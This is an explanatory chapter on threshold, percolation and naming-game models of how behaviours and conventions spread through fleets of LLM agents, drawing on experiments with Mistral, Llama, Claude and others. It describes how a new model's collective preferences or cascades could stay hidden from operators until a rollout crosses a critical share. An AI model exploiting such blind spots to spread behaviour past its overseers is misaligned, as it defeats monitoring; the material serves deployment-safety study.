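An agent may repeat an error after hearing it once, but wait for several partners to join a plan or endorse a claim before it does the same. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, showed political posts to the model Mistral 7B and told it how many of the accounts it followed had shared them. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared a post, the model almost never shared it. With 20 accounts, it became more likely than not to share the post once about six had done so.

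Such a requirement can turn the bend into a jump. Suppose every copy starts out taking part in a plan, but each sticks to it only while at least three of its partners do. Copies with fewer than three participating partners drop out, which can leave others with too few, and this continues until nobody else drops out. The copies that remain are the *3-core*. In general, a *k-core* is the largest group in which every member has at least k partners inside the group.

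On a random network, the 3-core appears when copies have an average of about 3.35 other copies among their partners, and according to *Introduction to graphs* it immediately contains about 27% of the copies. With eight partners per agent, this happens when copies make up 42% of agents. Raising their share from 41% to 42% therefore creates a large group, containing more than a quarter of the copies, that could keep the plan going.

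Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and Mendes explain in *k-core (bootstrap) percolation on complex networks* why the core cannot start small. Some members have exactly three partners in the core, so they drop out as soon as one partner leaves. Their departure can leave other members with only two partners, and those members then drop out too. Near the threshold, these chains of losses become so long that losing one member can remove a large part of the core. A core much smaller than 27% would collapse.

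The k-core shows which copies could sustain a behaviour that all of them already have. Whether the behaviour gets started is modelled by *bootstrap percolation*, in which a few agents start and others join once at least k of their partners are active. The two are easy to confuse, and older papers use both names for the k-core. *Bootstrap Percolation on Complex Networks* (Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues, 2010) solves the bootstrap model for networks from which a random fraction of agents is missing. In a fleet, the missing agents correspond to older agents that never take part.

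The next table applies their equations to a random network with eight partners per copy. A tenth of the copies start the behaviour on their own, and each of the others joins once three of its partners are active.

| Share of copies | Copies that end up active |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 10.9% |
| 70% | 14% |
| 75% | 92% |

The jump comes at a share of about 73%. Up to 20%, nearly all the active copies started on their own, so an operator would see the behaviour in individual agents but almost no sign that it spreads. Even at a share of 50%, it has spread to fewer than one copy in a hundred.

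In this fleet, the jump can occur only if copies make up more than 56% of the agents. Below that share, the number of active copies rises smoothly, however many start on their own. Baxter and colleagues found that the minimum is about 90% when each agent has five partners instead of eight. They also found that active agents join into a giant cluster at a lower threshold than the jump, with no visible change in the total number active. Operators who count active agents without mapping their links would therefore not see the cluster form.

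The form of the network also matters. If agents link only to others nearby, it is unclear whether the k-core still appears in the same kind of jump, according to *Equivalent-neighbor k-core percolation in two dimensions* (2026). Baxter and colleagues found that the jump disappears in very large power-law networks with exponents of 3 or less, because even a tiny fraction of starters activates a sizeable part of the network at any share.

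That last result depends on every agent needing the same number of active partners, which a hub with hundreds of partners reaches easily. If agents instead respond to the fraction of their partners that are active, hubs are no easier to activate than other agents. The Mistral agents fell between the two rules. With 152 contacts, they needed 12 to 18 of them to share before they were more likely than not to share themselves. That is two to three times as many as they needed with 20 contacts, but a much smaller fraction of their contacts.

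## Coordination cascades

Bootstrap percolation gives every agent the same requirement, such as three active partners. Agents in a real fleet probably differ. One may join a plan after a single partner does, another only after most of its partners have. An agent's *personal threshold* is the level of participation it waits for before acting, unlike the critical share p_c, which describes a whole population. A *cascade* occurs when agents act because enough others have acted, and their actions then lead still more agents to act.

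### A crowd of one hundred

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. The next has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person riots, the next a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third. Eventually all 100 are rioting.

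If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51.

Two nearly identical populations can therefore end in opposite states, sometimes by chance alone, so the outcome is weak evidence of what most members are like. Granovetter considered random crowds of 100 from a large city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody who would join after just one person. More than half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's distribution exactly.

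A little randomness in individual behaviour can remove this sensitivity. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, drew crowds of 100 from a population with an average threshold of 25. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the others stalled. When people sometimes acted too early or failed to act, with an average error rate of 3%, every crowd reached full participation, usually within about 25 rounds. Language models that sample their answers make similar errors, so a gap in their thresholds may only delay a cascade, and a short trial could end before the cascade happens.

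### Adding the share of copies

Let G(r) be the fraction of people whose personal threshold is r or lower. If a fraction r of the crowd takes part in one round, a fraction G(r) takes part in the next, so participation settles where r = G(r).

The same reasoning works for a fleet in which only copies of the new model ever join. Let r be the fraction of the whole fleet that is active and G(r) the fraction of copies with thresholds of r or lower. In a well-mixed population, activity then settles at the lowest solution of

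r = p G(r).

Suppose the copies' thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25% of the fleet. A copy with a threshold below zero starts on its own. The table shows the percentage of copies that end up active for each of three values of the standard deviation, given in percentage points.

| Share of copies | Deviation of 10 | Deviation of 15 | Deviation of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 4.9% | 17% |
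| 20% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 8.2% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.7% | 11% | 85% |
| 65% | 0.7% | over 99% | 92% |
| 100% | 0.8% | nearly all | nearly all |

With a deviation of 15 points, the response curve jumps at a share of about 63%. An operator comparing the 5% and 20% stages would see the active fraction of copies rise from 4.9% to 5.6%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. With a deviation of 25 points, the curve is steep but has no jump. A fifth of the copies are already active at a 20% share, so the operator would at least know that the behaviour exists.

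When thresholds have a standard deviation of 10 points, too few copies start on their own to set off a cascade at any share. Granovetter found the same boundary in a crowd that everyone can join. The number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly 100 as the standard deviation rises past 12.2.

That quiet state may still be fragile. At full deployment, if an outside event made about 4% of the copies start, almost all the others would follow. If the standard deviation of the thresholds were 5 points, 13% would have to start. If every copy had a threshold of exactly 25%, no others would follow when 24% started, but all of them would when 25% did. The more alike the copies are, the less participation grows before the jump and the more abrupt the jump is.

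Varied thresholds have the opposite effect because some agents join early and others hold out. *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators* (Karampourniotis, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2015) found that the tipping point disappears once thresholds vary enough, although the size of the cascade did not consistently rise or fall as the thresholds became more varied.

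Copies of one model probably have more similar thresholds than a mixture of older agents. Their thresholds are unlikely to be identical, since the copies have different prompts, tasks and numbers of partners.

### Deriving a threshold from payoffs

An agent may wait for others to act simply because it would not benefit from acting alone. Suppose agents exchange work in either an old format or a new one. Two agents gain 2 points each if both use the old format, 4 each if both use the new one, and nothing if their formats differ. Each agent must use the same format with all its partners.

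If a fraction x of an agent's partners use the new format, switching to it pays 4x on average and keeping the old one pays 2(1 − x). Switching therefore pays once x reaches one third. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, gives the general formula for this tipping share:

q = [u(old, old) − u(new, old)] / {[u(old, old) − u(new, old)] + [u(new, new) − u(old, new)]},

where u(a, b) is the payoff to an agent that uses a with a partner that uses b. The first difference is the loss from switching when the partner has not, and the second is the loss from failing to switch when the partner has. If software could translate the old format for every partner, keeping it would always gain 2 points, and q would rise from one third to one half.

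Suppose only copies of a new model can use the new format. If they make up less than one third of a well-mixed fleet, no copy gains by switching, even if all the other copies have switched. Above one third, the copies have two stable states, one for each format. At a 40% share, a copy gains by switching only if at least five sixths of the copies switch, because 40% × 5/6 is one third. At full deployment, one third of them is enough. A rollout could therefore pass one third without any visible change, and the fleet would become easier to tip as the share of copies grew.

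Agents that deal only with particular partners can tip in stages. Morris asked when a small group can convert an unlimited population, if every agent switches once a fraction q of its partners has. The *contagion threshold* is the highest q at which this is possible, and it depends on the network:

- On a line, where each agent has two neighbours, it is 1/2.
- On a square grid, it is 1/4 with four neighbours per agent and 3/8 if diagonal neighbours count too.
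- In a hierarchy where each agent has m subordinates, it is 1/(m + 1).

The contagion threshold, the highest tipping share at which a format can still spread through a network from a small group, never exceeds one half. A format with a tipping share of one third would spread along the line and across the grid with diagonals, but it would stall on the grid without diagonals and in a hierarchy with three subordinates per agent.

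Close-knit groups stop the new format from spreading. If every member of a group has more than two thirds of its partners inside the group, fewer than a third are outsiders, which is too few to make any member switch, so the group keeps the old format. By the same arithmetic, a small group of copies can keep the new format on its own if at least a third of each member's partners are in the group. If a company gives the new model to one department, the new format could therefore take hold there at a company-wide share of 5%.

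### When one agent can set off a cascade

In 2002, the sociologist Duncan Watts worked out the conditions under which a single starter can set off a cascade on a large random network. Early on, almost every agent exposed to the behaviour has just one active partner. For an agent with k partners, that is a fraction 1/k, so it joins only if its personal threshold is 1/k or lower. Watts called agents with thresholds this low *vulnerable*.

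Let d_k be the fraction of agents with k partners, c the average number of partners, and G again the distribution of personal thresholds. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, write the condition for a large cascade as

(1/c) Σ k(k − 1) d_k G(1/k) > 1.

As in percolation, the sum is the average number of further partners that the agent at the end of a link has, but here it counts only the partners of vulnerable agents.

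Suppose everyone's threshold is 18%, so that agents with five or fewer partners are vulnerable. On a random network with an average of four partners per agent, the sum is 1.73 and a cascade is possible. With an average of eight, the sum is only 0.34, because one active partner is too small a fraction to persuade most agents. Adding links therefore eventually stops cascades, whereas it always helps an error percolate. According to the survey *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), when agents have similar numbers of partners, cascades are possible if the threshold is below one divided by the average number of partners. For a threshold of 18%, the average must be below about 5.6.

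If older agents never join, only partners that are copies count, so the whole sum is multiplied by p. With four partners per agent, the critical share of copies is 1/1.73, or 58%. The percolation threshold for an error that every copy passes on would be 25% on the same network. With eight partners, a single starter cannot set off a large cascade at any share of copies.

A minority of easily persuaded copies can change this result. Suppose a fifth of the copies act as soon as one partner does, however many partners they have, while the rest keep the 18% threshold. With eight partners per agent, the sum rises from 0.34 to 1.87, and a critical share appears at 53%. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal likewise found that whether cascades can still occur in well-connected networks depends on the number of agents with very low thresholds rather than on how widely thresholds vary.

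These thresholds assume an infinite network and one starter. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) showed in simulations that cascades can also occur in a finite network where the condition rules them out. Two active agents may share a more resistant partner, which joins because it sees both of them. The behaviour can then spread from one cluster of vulnerable agents to another. A calculated threshold of 58% therefore does not guarantee safety at 50%.

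### Sharing posts on a network

Baumann and Starnini tested this kind of theory on language models. They placed 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B on three types of network. Two were random, with averages of two and five contacts per agent. The third was a Barabási–Albert network, with an average of about six contacts per agent and a few highly connected hubs.

At the start of each run, a randomly chosen fraction of the agents, the *seed fraction*, shared a political post. Whenever more of an agent's contacts shared the post, the model received the post and the number of contacts who had shared it so far, and answered yes or no to sharing it. Baumann and Starnini prompted the model to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. Agents had no memory of earlier decisions and could not withdraw a post after sharing it. The researchers tested four posts, with 100 runs at each of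 12 seed fractions for almost every combination of post and network.

The tipping seed is the seed fraction at which the cascade reaches half of the agents. Depending on the post, it ranged from 5.6% to 14.7% on the Barabási–Albert network and from 5.9% to 20.6% on the denser random network. The table gives tipping seeds calculated from the responses of individual agents, which differ slightly from those in the full simulations.

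| Post | Random, 2 contacts | Random, 5 contacts | Barabási–Albert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| The police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Migration must be stopped | none up to 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

Replacing "limited" with "stopped" in a post roughly doubled the tipping seed on the two denser networks. Testing one post could therefore give a poor estimate of the tipping seed for another post on the same subject.

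On the sparsest network, the gun post's final reach jumped to about 73% of agents at a seed of about 1.6%, or 16 starters out of 1,000. The reach of the other three posts grew smoothly with the seed, so their table entries only mark where reach passes one half.

The difference came from agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun post, the agent had an 82% chance of sharing it, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. Watts's sum was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. A value of 0.79 is too low for a single starter to reach much of a large network, but close enough to 1 that a small group of starters can.

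### Why the number of contacts matters

Watts's model assumes agents respond to the fraction of their contacts who have acted, but the Mistral agents followed neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed count. They almost never shared a post that 2 of 10 contacts had shared. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the agents' probability of sharing it ranged from 20% to 94%, depending on the post.

Baumann and Starnini therefore measured the response separately for 147 numbers of contacts, from 1 to 155. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers, which took about two million queries per post. They then replaced the language model with random draws from the measured probabilities, and these simplified agents closely reproduced the cascades of the full simulations. Standard equations for cascades on networks gave nearly the same results without simulating individual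 agents.

The equations have to account for repeated chances to share. If f(m, k) is the probability that an agent shares when m of its k contacts have done so, the probability that it has shared by that point is

1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

An agent with a 20% chance of sharing at each of three exposures will share 49% of the time. It behaves exactly as if it had drawn a threshold at random beforehand and kept it, so identical copies can have different thresholds. The thresholds are spread out if the copies' probability of acting rises gradually with the number of exposures, and identical if it rises in one step.

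Cruder measurements gave poor predictions. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over all numbers of contacts, the predicted tipping seed on the Barabási–Albert network was too low, at 1% or less, compared with 4 to 13% for the full measurement. That average gives rare hubs the same weight as ordinary agents, and hubs share after a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the same method erred in the other direction and failed to predict the large cascade.

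Giving every agent the response of one with 155 contacts was usually worse. When the researchers applied that response to the fraction of contacts who had shared the post, every network tipped at 0.5%, the lowest seed they tried. When they applied it to the number of contacts who had shared, the post barely spread. A tester who measures how readily copies follow the others in one large group could make either mistake.

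The full measurement succeeded because the agents saw only the post and two numbers. Measuring their response to every relevant combination therefore captured everything that could affect their decisions. Agents with memories, different instructions or access to one another's arguments would need more measurements. The results also come from one small model and one prompt.

### Herding in 13 models

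*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider range of models. It adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs after seeing how often others had downloaded each one. The new version used the titles and lyrics of 48 AI-generated songs. Each agent received a profile with an age, a country and favourite genres, picked four titles, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend.

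For each model, the researchers created 17 separate populations, or worlds. In one world of 1,440 agents, no agent saw earlier recommendations. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations every song had already received. In another eight of the same size, the list was also sorted by popularity. Across all 13 models, the experiment used 168,480 agents.

When agents could see the counts, every model's recommendations moved away from what its agents chose independently. Hashemi and colleagues measured this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The average across models was about nine times the human value with unsorted lists and four times with sorted ones. The human comparison is approximate because the people in Music Lab listened to different songs and downloaded them instead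 of recommending them.

The worlds also diverged from one another, even though those in each set shared the same model, songs and procedure. In the models without reasoning, a song's share of recommendations differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points between two worlds with sorted lists, which is more than the average song's entire share of 2.1%. When agents chose independently, the difference was about 0.3 points.

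The earliest agents largely determined which songs won. In all 13 models, when the lists were sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small model whose early choices had a correlation of 0.998 with later ones, while independent appeal had a correlation of 0.118 with popularity.

More capable models diverged less from independent choice. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 with sorted lists and −0.55 with unsorted lists, though the second figure fell just short of the usual standard of significance. Models without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models when lists were unsorted and 3.2 times as far when they were sorted. GPT-5 nearly matched the human value with sorted lists.

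Resistance did not make the models reliable at correcting mistakes. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later choices agreed more closely with independent appeal than earlier ones did. Among the language models, agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the average change was about zero with sorted lists. A longer run might have corrected some of the errors.

For an operator, differences between worlds are a separate problem from the share of copies. A rollout produces only one history, so it may look safe because early choices happened to favour a harmless option, even when the same model at the same share would have settled on a harmful one in another run.

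### From starters to copies

In both experiments, every agent in a given population ran the same model throughout, so neither varied the share of agents running a new model. Baumann and Starnini varied the fraction of agents that began sharing, and Hashemi and colleagues varied what agents could see of earlier choices. Applying either result to a rollout requires assumptions about how often copies of the new model start a behaviour and how agents running older models respond to it.

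Suppose older agents never start the behaviour but join in exactly as copies do. If a fraction s of the copies start on their own, the seed fraction is s × p. If a quarter of the copies started, then on the random network with five contacts per agent, the gun post would tip when copies reached a 23% share, and "Migration must be stopped" would tip at 84%. If only 5% of the copies started, none of the four posts would tip on that network, even at full deployment.

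If older agents also start as often as copies do, the share makes no difference. A cascade that can happen will probably happen before the rollout begins.

The opposite assumption is that older agents never join. They then break the chain between copies and also lower the fraction of contacts a copy sees acting, because it still counts them as contacts who have not acted. At a 20% share, a copy with ten contacts has two other copies among them on average. Even if both shared a post, the copy would see only 2 of 10 contacts sharing it, a level at which the Mistral agents almost never shared. At full deployment, all ten contacts could share the post, and the copy would very probably share it too.

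Older agents will often fall between these cases, especially if they run an earlier version of the same model. Baumann and Starnini expect that populations with a mix of models will require measuring each model's response separately. An operator who tests only the new model therefore lacks half the information needed to calculate the critical share.

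## Convention formation and critical mass

In the cascade experiments above, agents could not take back a post they had shared. Many choices in a fleet are easier to reverse. For example, two agents that exchange dates can each write the day first or the month first, and can switch next time. Neither order is better, but both agents do worse if their choices differ. A *convention* is an arbitrary pattern of behaviour, such as a date order, that a whole group shares and that each member has reason to follow as long as the others do.

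A few committed agents, which refuse to follow a convention, can sometimes overturn it. The *critical mass* is the smallest fraction of committed agents needed to do so. Researchers have calculated it from equations and measured it in groups of people and groups of language models, and their results range from below 1% to well above half.

### The naming game

Most of these measurements use the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a name for something. No agent sees the whole group, and nothing rewards agreement beyond the pair that is meeting. In the classical version, which *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) sets out, every agent keeps a list of words that starts empty. The game then repeats four steps:

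1. Chance picks a speaker and a listener.
2. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the listener's list contains the word, both agents delete all their other words.
4. If it does not, the listener adds the word to its list.

At first the lists grow, because most words are new to the listener. Successful meetings then shorten the lists and make them more alike, and the group rapidly settles on one word. All words start out equal, so which one the group adopts depends on chance.

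### Committed agents in the naming game

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) worked out what happens when some agents never change their word. Their model has two words, A and B. A fraction w of the population is committed to A, and all other agents start with B.

An ordinary agent that hears A for the first time keeps both A and B. If it next hears B, it deletes A, and if it hears A again, it deletes B. When few agents are committed, nearly all the agents holding both words hear B next and delete A. With more committed agents, more ordinary agents hold both words at any moment. They say A half the time, so they begin to convert one another.

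In a large well-mixed population, let a, b and d be the fractions of agents that are not committed and hold only A, only B, or both. They change at the rates

da/dt = −ab + d² + ad + (3/2)wd,

db/dt = −ab + d² + bd − wb,

with a + b + d = 1 − w. Solving for the state in which nothing changes shows how little the committed agents achieve at first. When they make up 5% of the population, 89% of all agents still know only B. This falls to 79% with 8% committed and to 65% just below 9.8%. Just above 9.8%, the state in which B dominates no longer exists, and everyone ends up with A.

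In a finite population, a lucky run of meetings will eventually establish A even below the critical mass, but Xie and colleagues found that the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents. Above the critical mass, it grows only logarithmically.

The 10% figure depends on details of the game. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) puts the critical mass at about 7% if only the listener updates its list. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) puts it between 10 and 40% when agents differ in how firmly they are committed.

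### An experiment with people

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar game played by 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired group members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise, and they saw only their own choice and their partner's.

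Every group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the other five, confederates made up 25 to 27%, and between 72% and 100% of the other participants switched to the new name. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

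A short calculation shows where a figure near 25% comes from. Suppose that each ordinary player remembers the names its last M partners used and repeats the more common one. Let r be the fraction of all players using the new name, and H(r) the chance that the new name is in the majority among M remembered names, with a tie counting as half. Use of the new name then settles at the lowest solution of

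r = w + (1 − w) H(r).

This has the same form as the cascade equation, with the committed players as the starters. The low solution disappears at w = 24% when M = 12, which is close to the memory length that Centola and colleagues estimated from their participants' choices. Their simulations of large groups gave a threshold of 24.3%.

In the equation, the critical mass also depends strongly on memory. It is 11% if players remember three meetings, 17% for five and 39% for 100. An ordinary player with a short memory will fairly often meet two or three committed players in a row and switch, whereas such a run has little effect on a player with a long memory. Developers set the memory length of language-model agents, so a software update that increases it could make the agents' conventions harder to overturn.

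### Why 25% is not a universal figure

The main criticism of the 25% figure is that it describes one setting. Centola and colleagues do not expect it to hold universally. They tested no minority between 21 and 25%. Their participants met strangers at random, could change names freely and had nothing at stake except coordination. Published estimates for other settings range from 3.5 to 40%, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024).

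Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, showed that the critical mass can be far smaller when two features of the naming game are changed. First, agents could meet in groups, which reached agreement only if every listener already knew the speaker's word. Second, agents were reluctant to change, so even when agreement was possible, they deleted their other words only with a certain probability.

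On a contact network recorded among 327 people at a French high school, one committed agent overturned the convention in 95% of runs when agents deleted their other words with probability 0.336. When agents always deleted their other words, a single committed agent made little progress.

Reluctance to change helps the minority because an agent that has learned the new word must also delete it for the old convention to recover. Reluctant agents keep both words for longer and continue to use the new one, so it spreads far beyond the committed agent's own contacts. If they are too reluctant, neither word wins. With 3% committed, the two words coexisted when the probability was 0.28, and the minority won when it was 0.41.

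Group size has two opposing effects. In larger groups, it is less likely that every listener knows the new word, but each agreement converts more agents at once. As groups grew from two members to five, the minority prevailed across a narrower range of probabilities. With much larger groups, the range widened again.

A threshold may also be the wrong thing to look for. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates committed agents that move through a network by swapping places with their neighbours. In most configurations, the whole population eventually adopted their behaviour, and the size of the committed minority mainly affected how long that took. So if the copies in a fleet keep changing partners, a week without change at a 5% share may only mean that a week was too short.

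### Groups of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the naming game. Paired agents simultaneously chose a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last few meetings in the prompt but was not told that it belonged to a population.

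Most groups had 24 agents, all running the same model. The four models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents had ten letters to choose from, and all but the Llama 2 groups settled on one letter within 15 rounds. Each agent took about one turn per round on average. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups favored one option even when their members had no initial preference. Offered only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. All 40 Llama 3 groups, 36 of 40 Llama 2 groups and 26 of 40 Claude groups also settled on M. The bias arose from how agents responded to their histories. By the third meeting, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 56% of the time.

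The researchers then gave every agent a memory of nothing but successful meetings with one letter, and added agents committed to the other.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

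The critical mass therefore depends on the model and on which letter the group already uses. The figures are coarse, since one agent is about 4% of a group of 24, and for three of the models the researchers counted only changes within 30 rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) later tested more models and also found a wide spread. Two models tipped at 20%, five needed 30% or more, two did not tip at any committed fraction the researchers tried, and two never formed a convention.

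Critics have objected that the models may have seen the naming game in their training data, and that repeating a word that has just worked is trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the interesting step is how a whole group settles on one word when its pairs may agree on different ones. The original experiments also produced group preferences with random strings in place of letters and with reworded prompts. The objection matters less to an operator than to a social scientist, because a fleet's change of convention is real whether or not its model recognises the game.

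### Busy accounts and quiet accounts

In all these language-model experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues instead put agents on networks, including the one described earlier, which has 10,000 agents and a few hubs.

The simulation used stored policies because querying a language model at every meeting would have cost too much. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had shown four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) every possible memory of up to five meetings. For each memory, they recorded the probability that the model would choose each word in a pair, using eleven pairs such as "her" and "his". Each agent in the simulation looked up its current memory and drew a word according to the recorded probabilities.

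Passaro and colleagues placed committed agents on the best-connected positions, the least-connected positions or random ones. They ran 200 simulations for each committed fraction and searched for the fraction that overturned the convention in half of them. The table gives the median of this fraction over all models, word pairs and directions. Each meeting has two places, and the table also gives the fraction of these places that committed agents fill, calculated from how many partners they have.

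| Position of committed agents | Critical mass, uneven network | Places in meetings | Critical mass, more even network | Places in meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Least-connected | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

On the uneven network, the critical mass varies thirteenfold depending on which positions its members occupy, but the fraction of meetings they take part in hardly changes. Each meeting in the simulation activates a random link, so an agent with 54 partners takes part in about six times as many meetings as the average agent. A few such agents can therefore take part in as many meetings as a large number of agents with few partners.

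An operator who counts accounts can therefore badly misjudge how far a rollout has gone. On the uneven network, a random 5% of accounts fills 5% of places in meetings, while the busiest 5% fills about 24% and the quietest 5% about 2%. If copies behaved like committed agents, a rollout that started with the busiest accounts would typically pass the critical mass before reaching 3% of accounts. Older agents would then change their convention too, so the effect would spread beyond the accounts in the rollout.

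Starting with the quietest accounts has the opposite problem. At 20% of accounts, the copies would fill only 9% of places, and the convention would typically survive. The operator might take this as evidence about a 20% share, although a random rollout to 9% of accounts would have produced the same exposure. The operator could avoid this mistake by recording the copies' share of meetings as well as their share of accounts.

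The medians hide large differences between models. With random placement on the uneven network, the median for a single model and direction ranged from 0.1% to 37%. Testing in a well-mixed group could also mislead. Overturning Phi-4's more robust conventions took 29% committed agents when everyone could meet, but only 13% when each agent had four partners. For Llama 3.1, the threshold was lower when everyone could meet (24%) than when each agent had four partners (31%).

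### When copies act like committed agents

Copies of a new model are not usually committed, because they respond to what happened in earlier meetings. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that a Llama 3.1 agent whose first meeting succeeded used the same letter again 99.4% of the time. If it failed, the agent switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. If such a copy joined a population with an established convention, it would nearly always follow that convention from the second meeting on.

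Copies come closer to being committed when their history cannot affect their choice. For example, a system prompt may prescribe one date format, the surrounding software may accept only one, or training may have made a habit so strong that contrary examples do not shift it. In these cases the share of copies equals the committed fraction, so the measured critical masses apply directly.

Forgetting can have a similar effect. When Llama 3 agents with no memory could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A. An agent that started every meeting with an empty memory would keep choosing A however often it failed. If its memory were instead cleared every five meetings, and it conformed after the first meeting each time, it would act like a committed agent about a fifth of the time. If such copies made up 50% of the population, they would exert roughly as much pressure as a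 10% share of committed agents.

### Preferences that stay hidden in a minority

A copy that conforms may still have a preference that appears only among other copies. This seems true of Llama 3.1. After two successful meetings with Q, an agent chose M only 1.1% of the time. But when all 24 agents remembered only Q, the group switched to M without any committed agents.

The cause may be a small asymmetry in how agents react to a partner's unexpected choice. An agent that had used Q twice, and whose second partner used M, switched to M 94% of the time. In the reverse case, agents switched from M to Q 84% of the time. An occasional M therefore spreads more easily than an occasional Q among copies of the model, but it would not spread among older agents that ignored it. A small rollout into a population that used Q would probably have shown near-perfect conformity, although Flint Ashery and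 colleagues did not test mixed populations.

The mean-field model that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to language models can show how the two kinds of behaviour are related. Suppose older agents have no leaning and copies lean towards a new convention with strength h. With a share p of copies, the balance m between the new convention (1) and the old one (−1) satisfies

m = p tanh[β(m + h)] + (1 − p) tanh(βm).

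In the next table, β = 2 and the population starts with the old convention. The middle column shows how often a single copy among older agents would use the new convention.

| Leaning of the copies, h | Use of the new convention by a single copy | Share at which the population tips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | never |
| 0.2 | 5% | never |
| 0.3 | 7% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 54% | 18% |
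| Committed | 100% | 16% |

Commitment is thus the extreme end of a range of leanings. Copies with a leaning of 1.0 still follow the old convention almost half the time when alone, yet they tip the population at nearly the same share as committed agents. With weaker leanings, the threshold is far above the share that the early steps of a rollout reach. Copies that use the new convention 5% of the time look much like copies that use it 7% of the time in a small trial, but only the 7% copies would change the population at full deployment.

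The preference is partly visible in this model, since even a leaning of 0.3 more than triples the 2% rate of an agent without one. But an operator would have to know which behaviour to count, and asking a single agent for its preference may not reveal which one. In the experiments by Flint and colleagues, the four models had nearly the same individual tendency to choose "her" or "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

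The calculation also assumes that copies and older agents follow the majority equally strongly, but experiments with mixed populations suggest that they may not. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that the stronger model's convention took over in naming games between models from seven families. Language models tended to repeat the most common word in their memory, and larger models did so more strongly. This favours the larger model's word when no convention exists yet. Once a convention is established, the same tendency could make a lone copy of a larger model conform more closely than the model it replaces, making its preference harder to detect.

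An operator also cannot reliably measure these tendencies by testing copies only with each other. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) compared how much models changed their answers in response to copies of themselves and to different models. Susceptibility differed between the two settings, and in some pairings a model moved away from its peer's answer.

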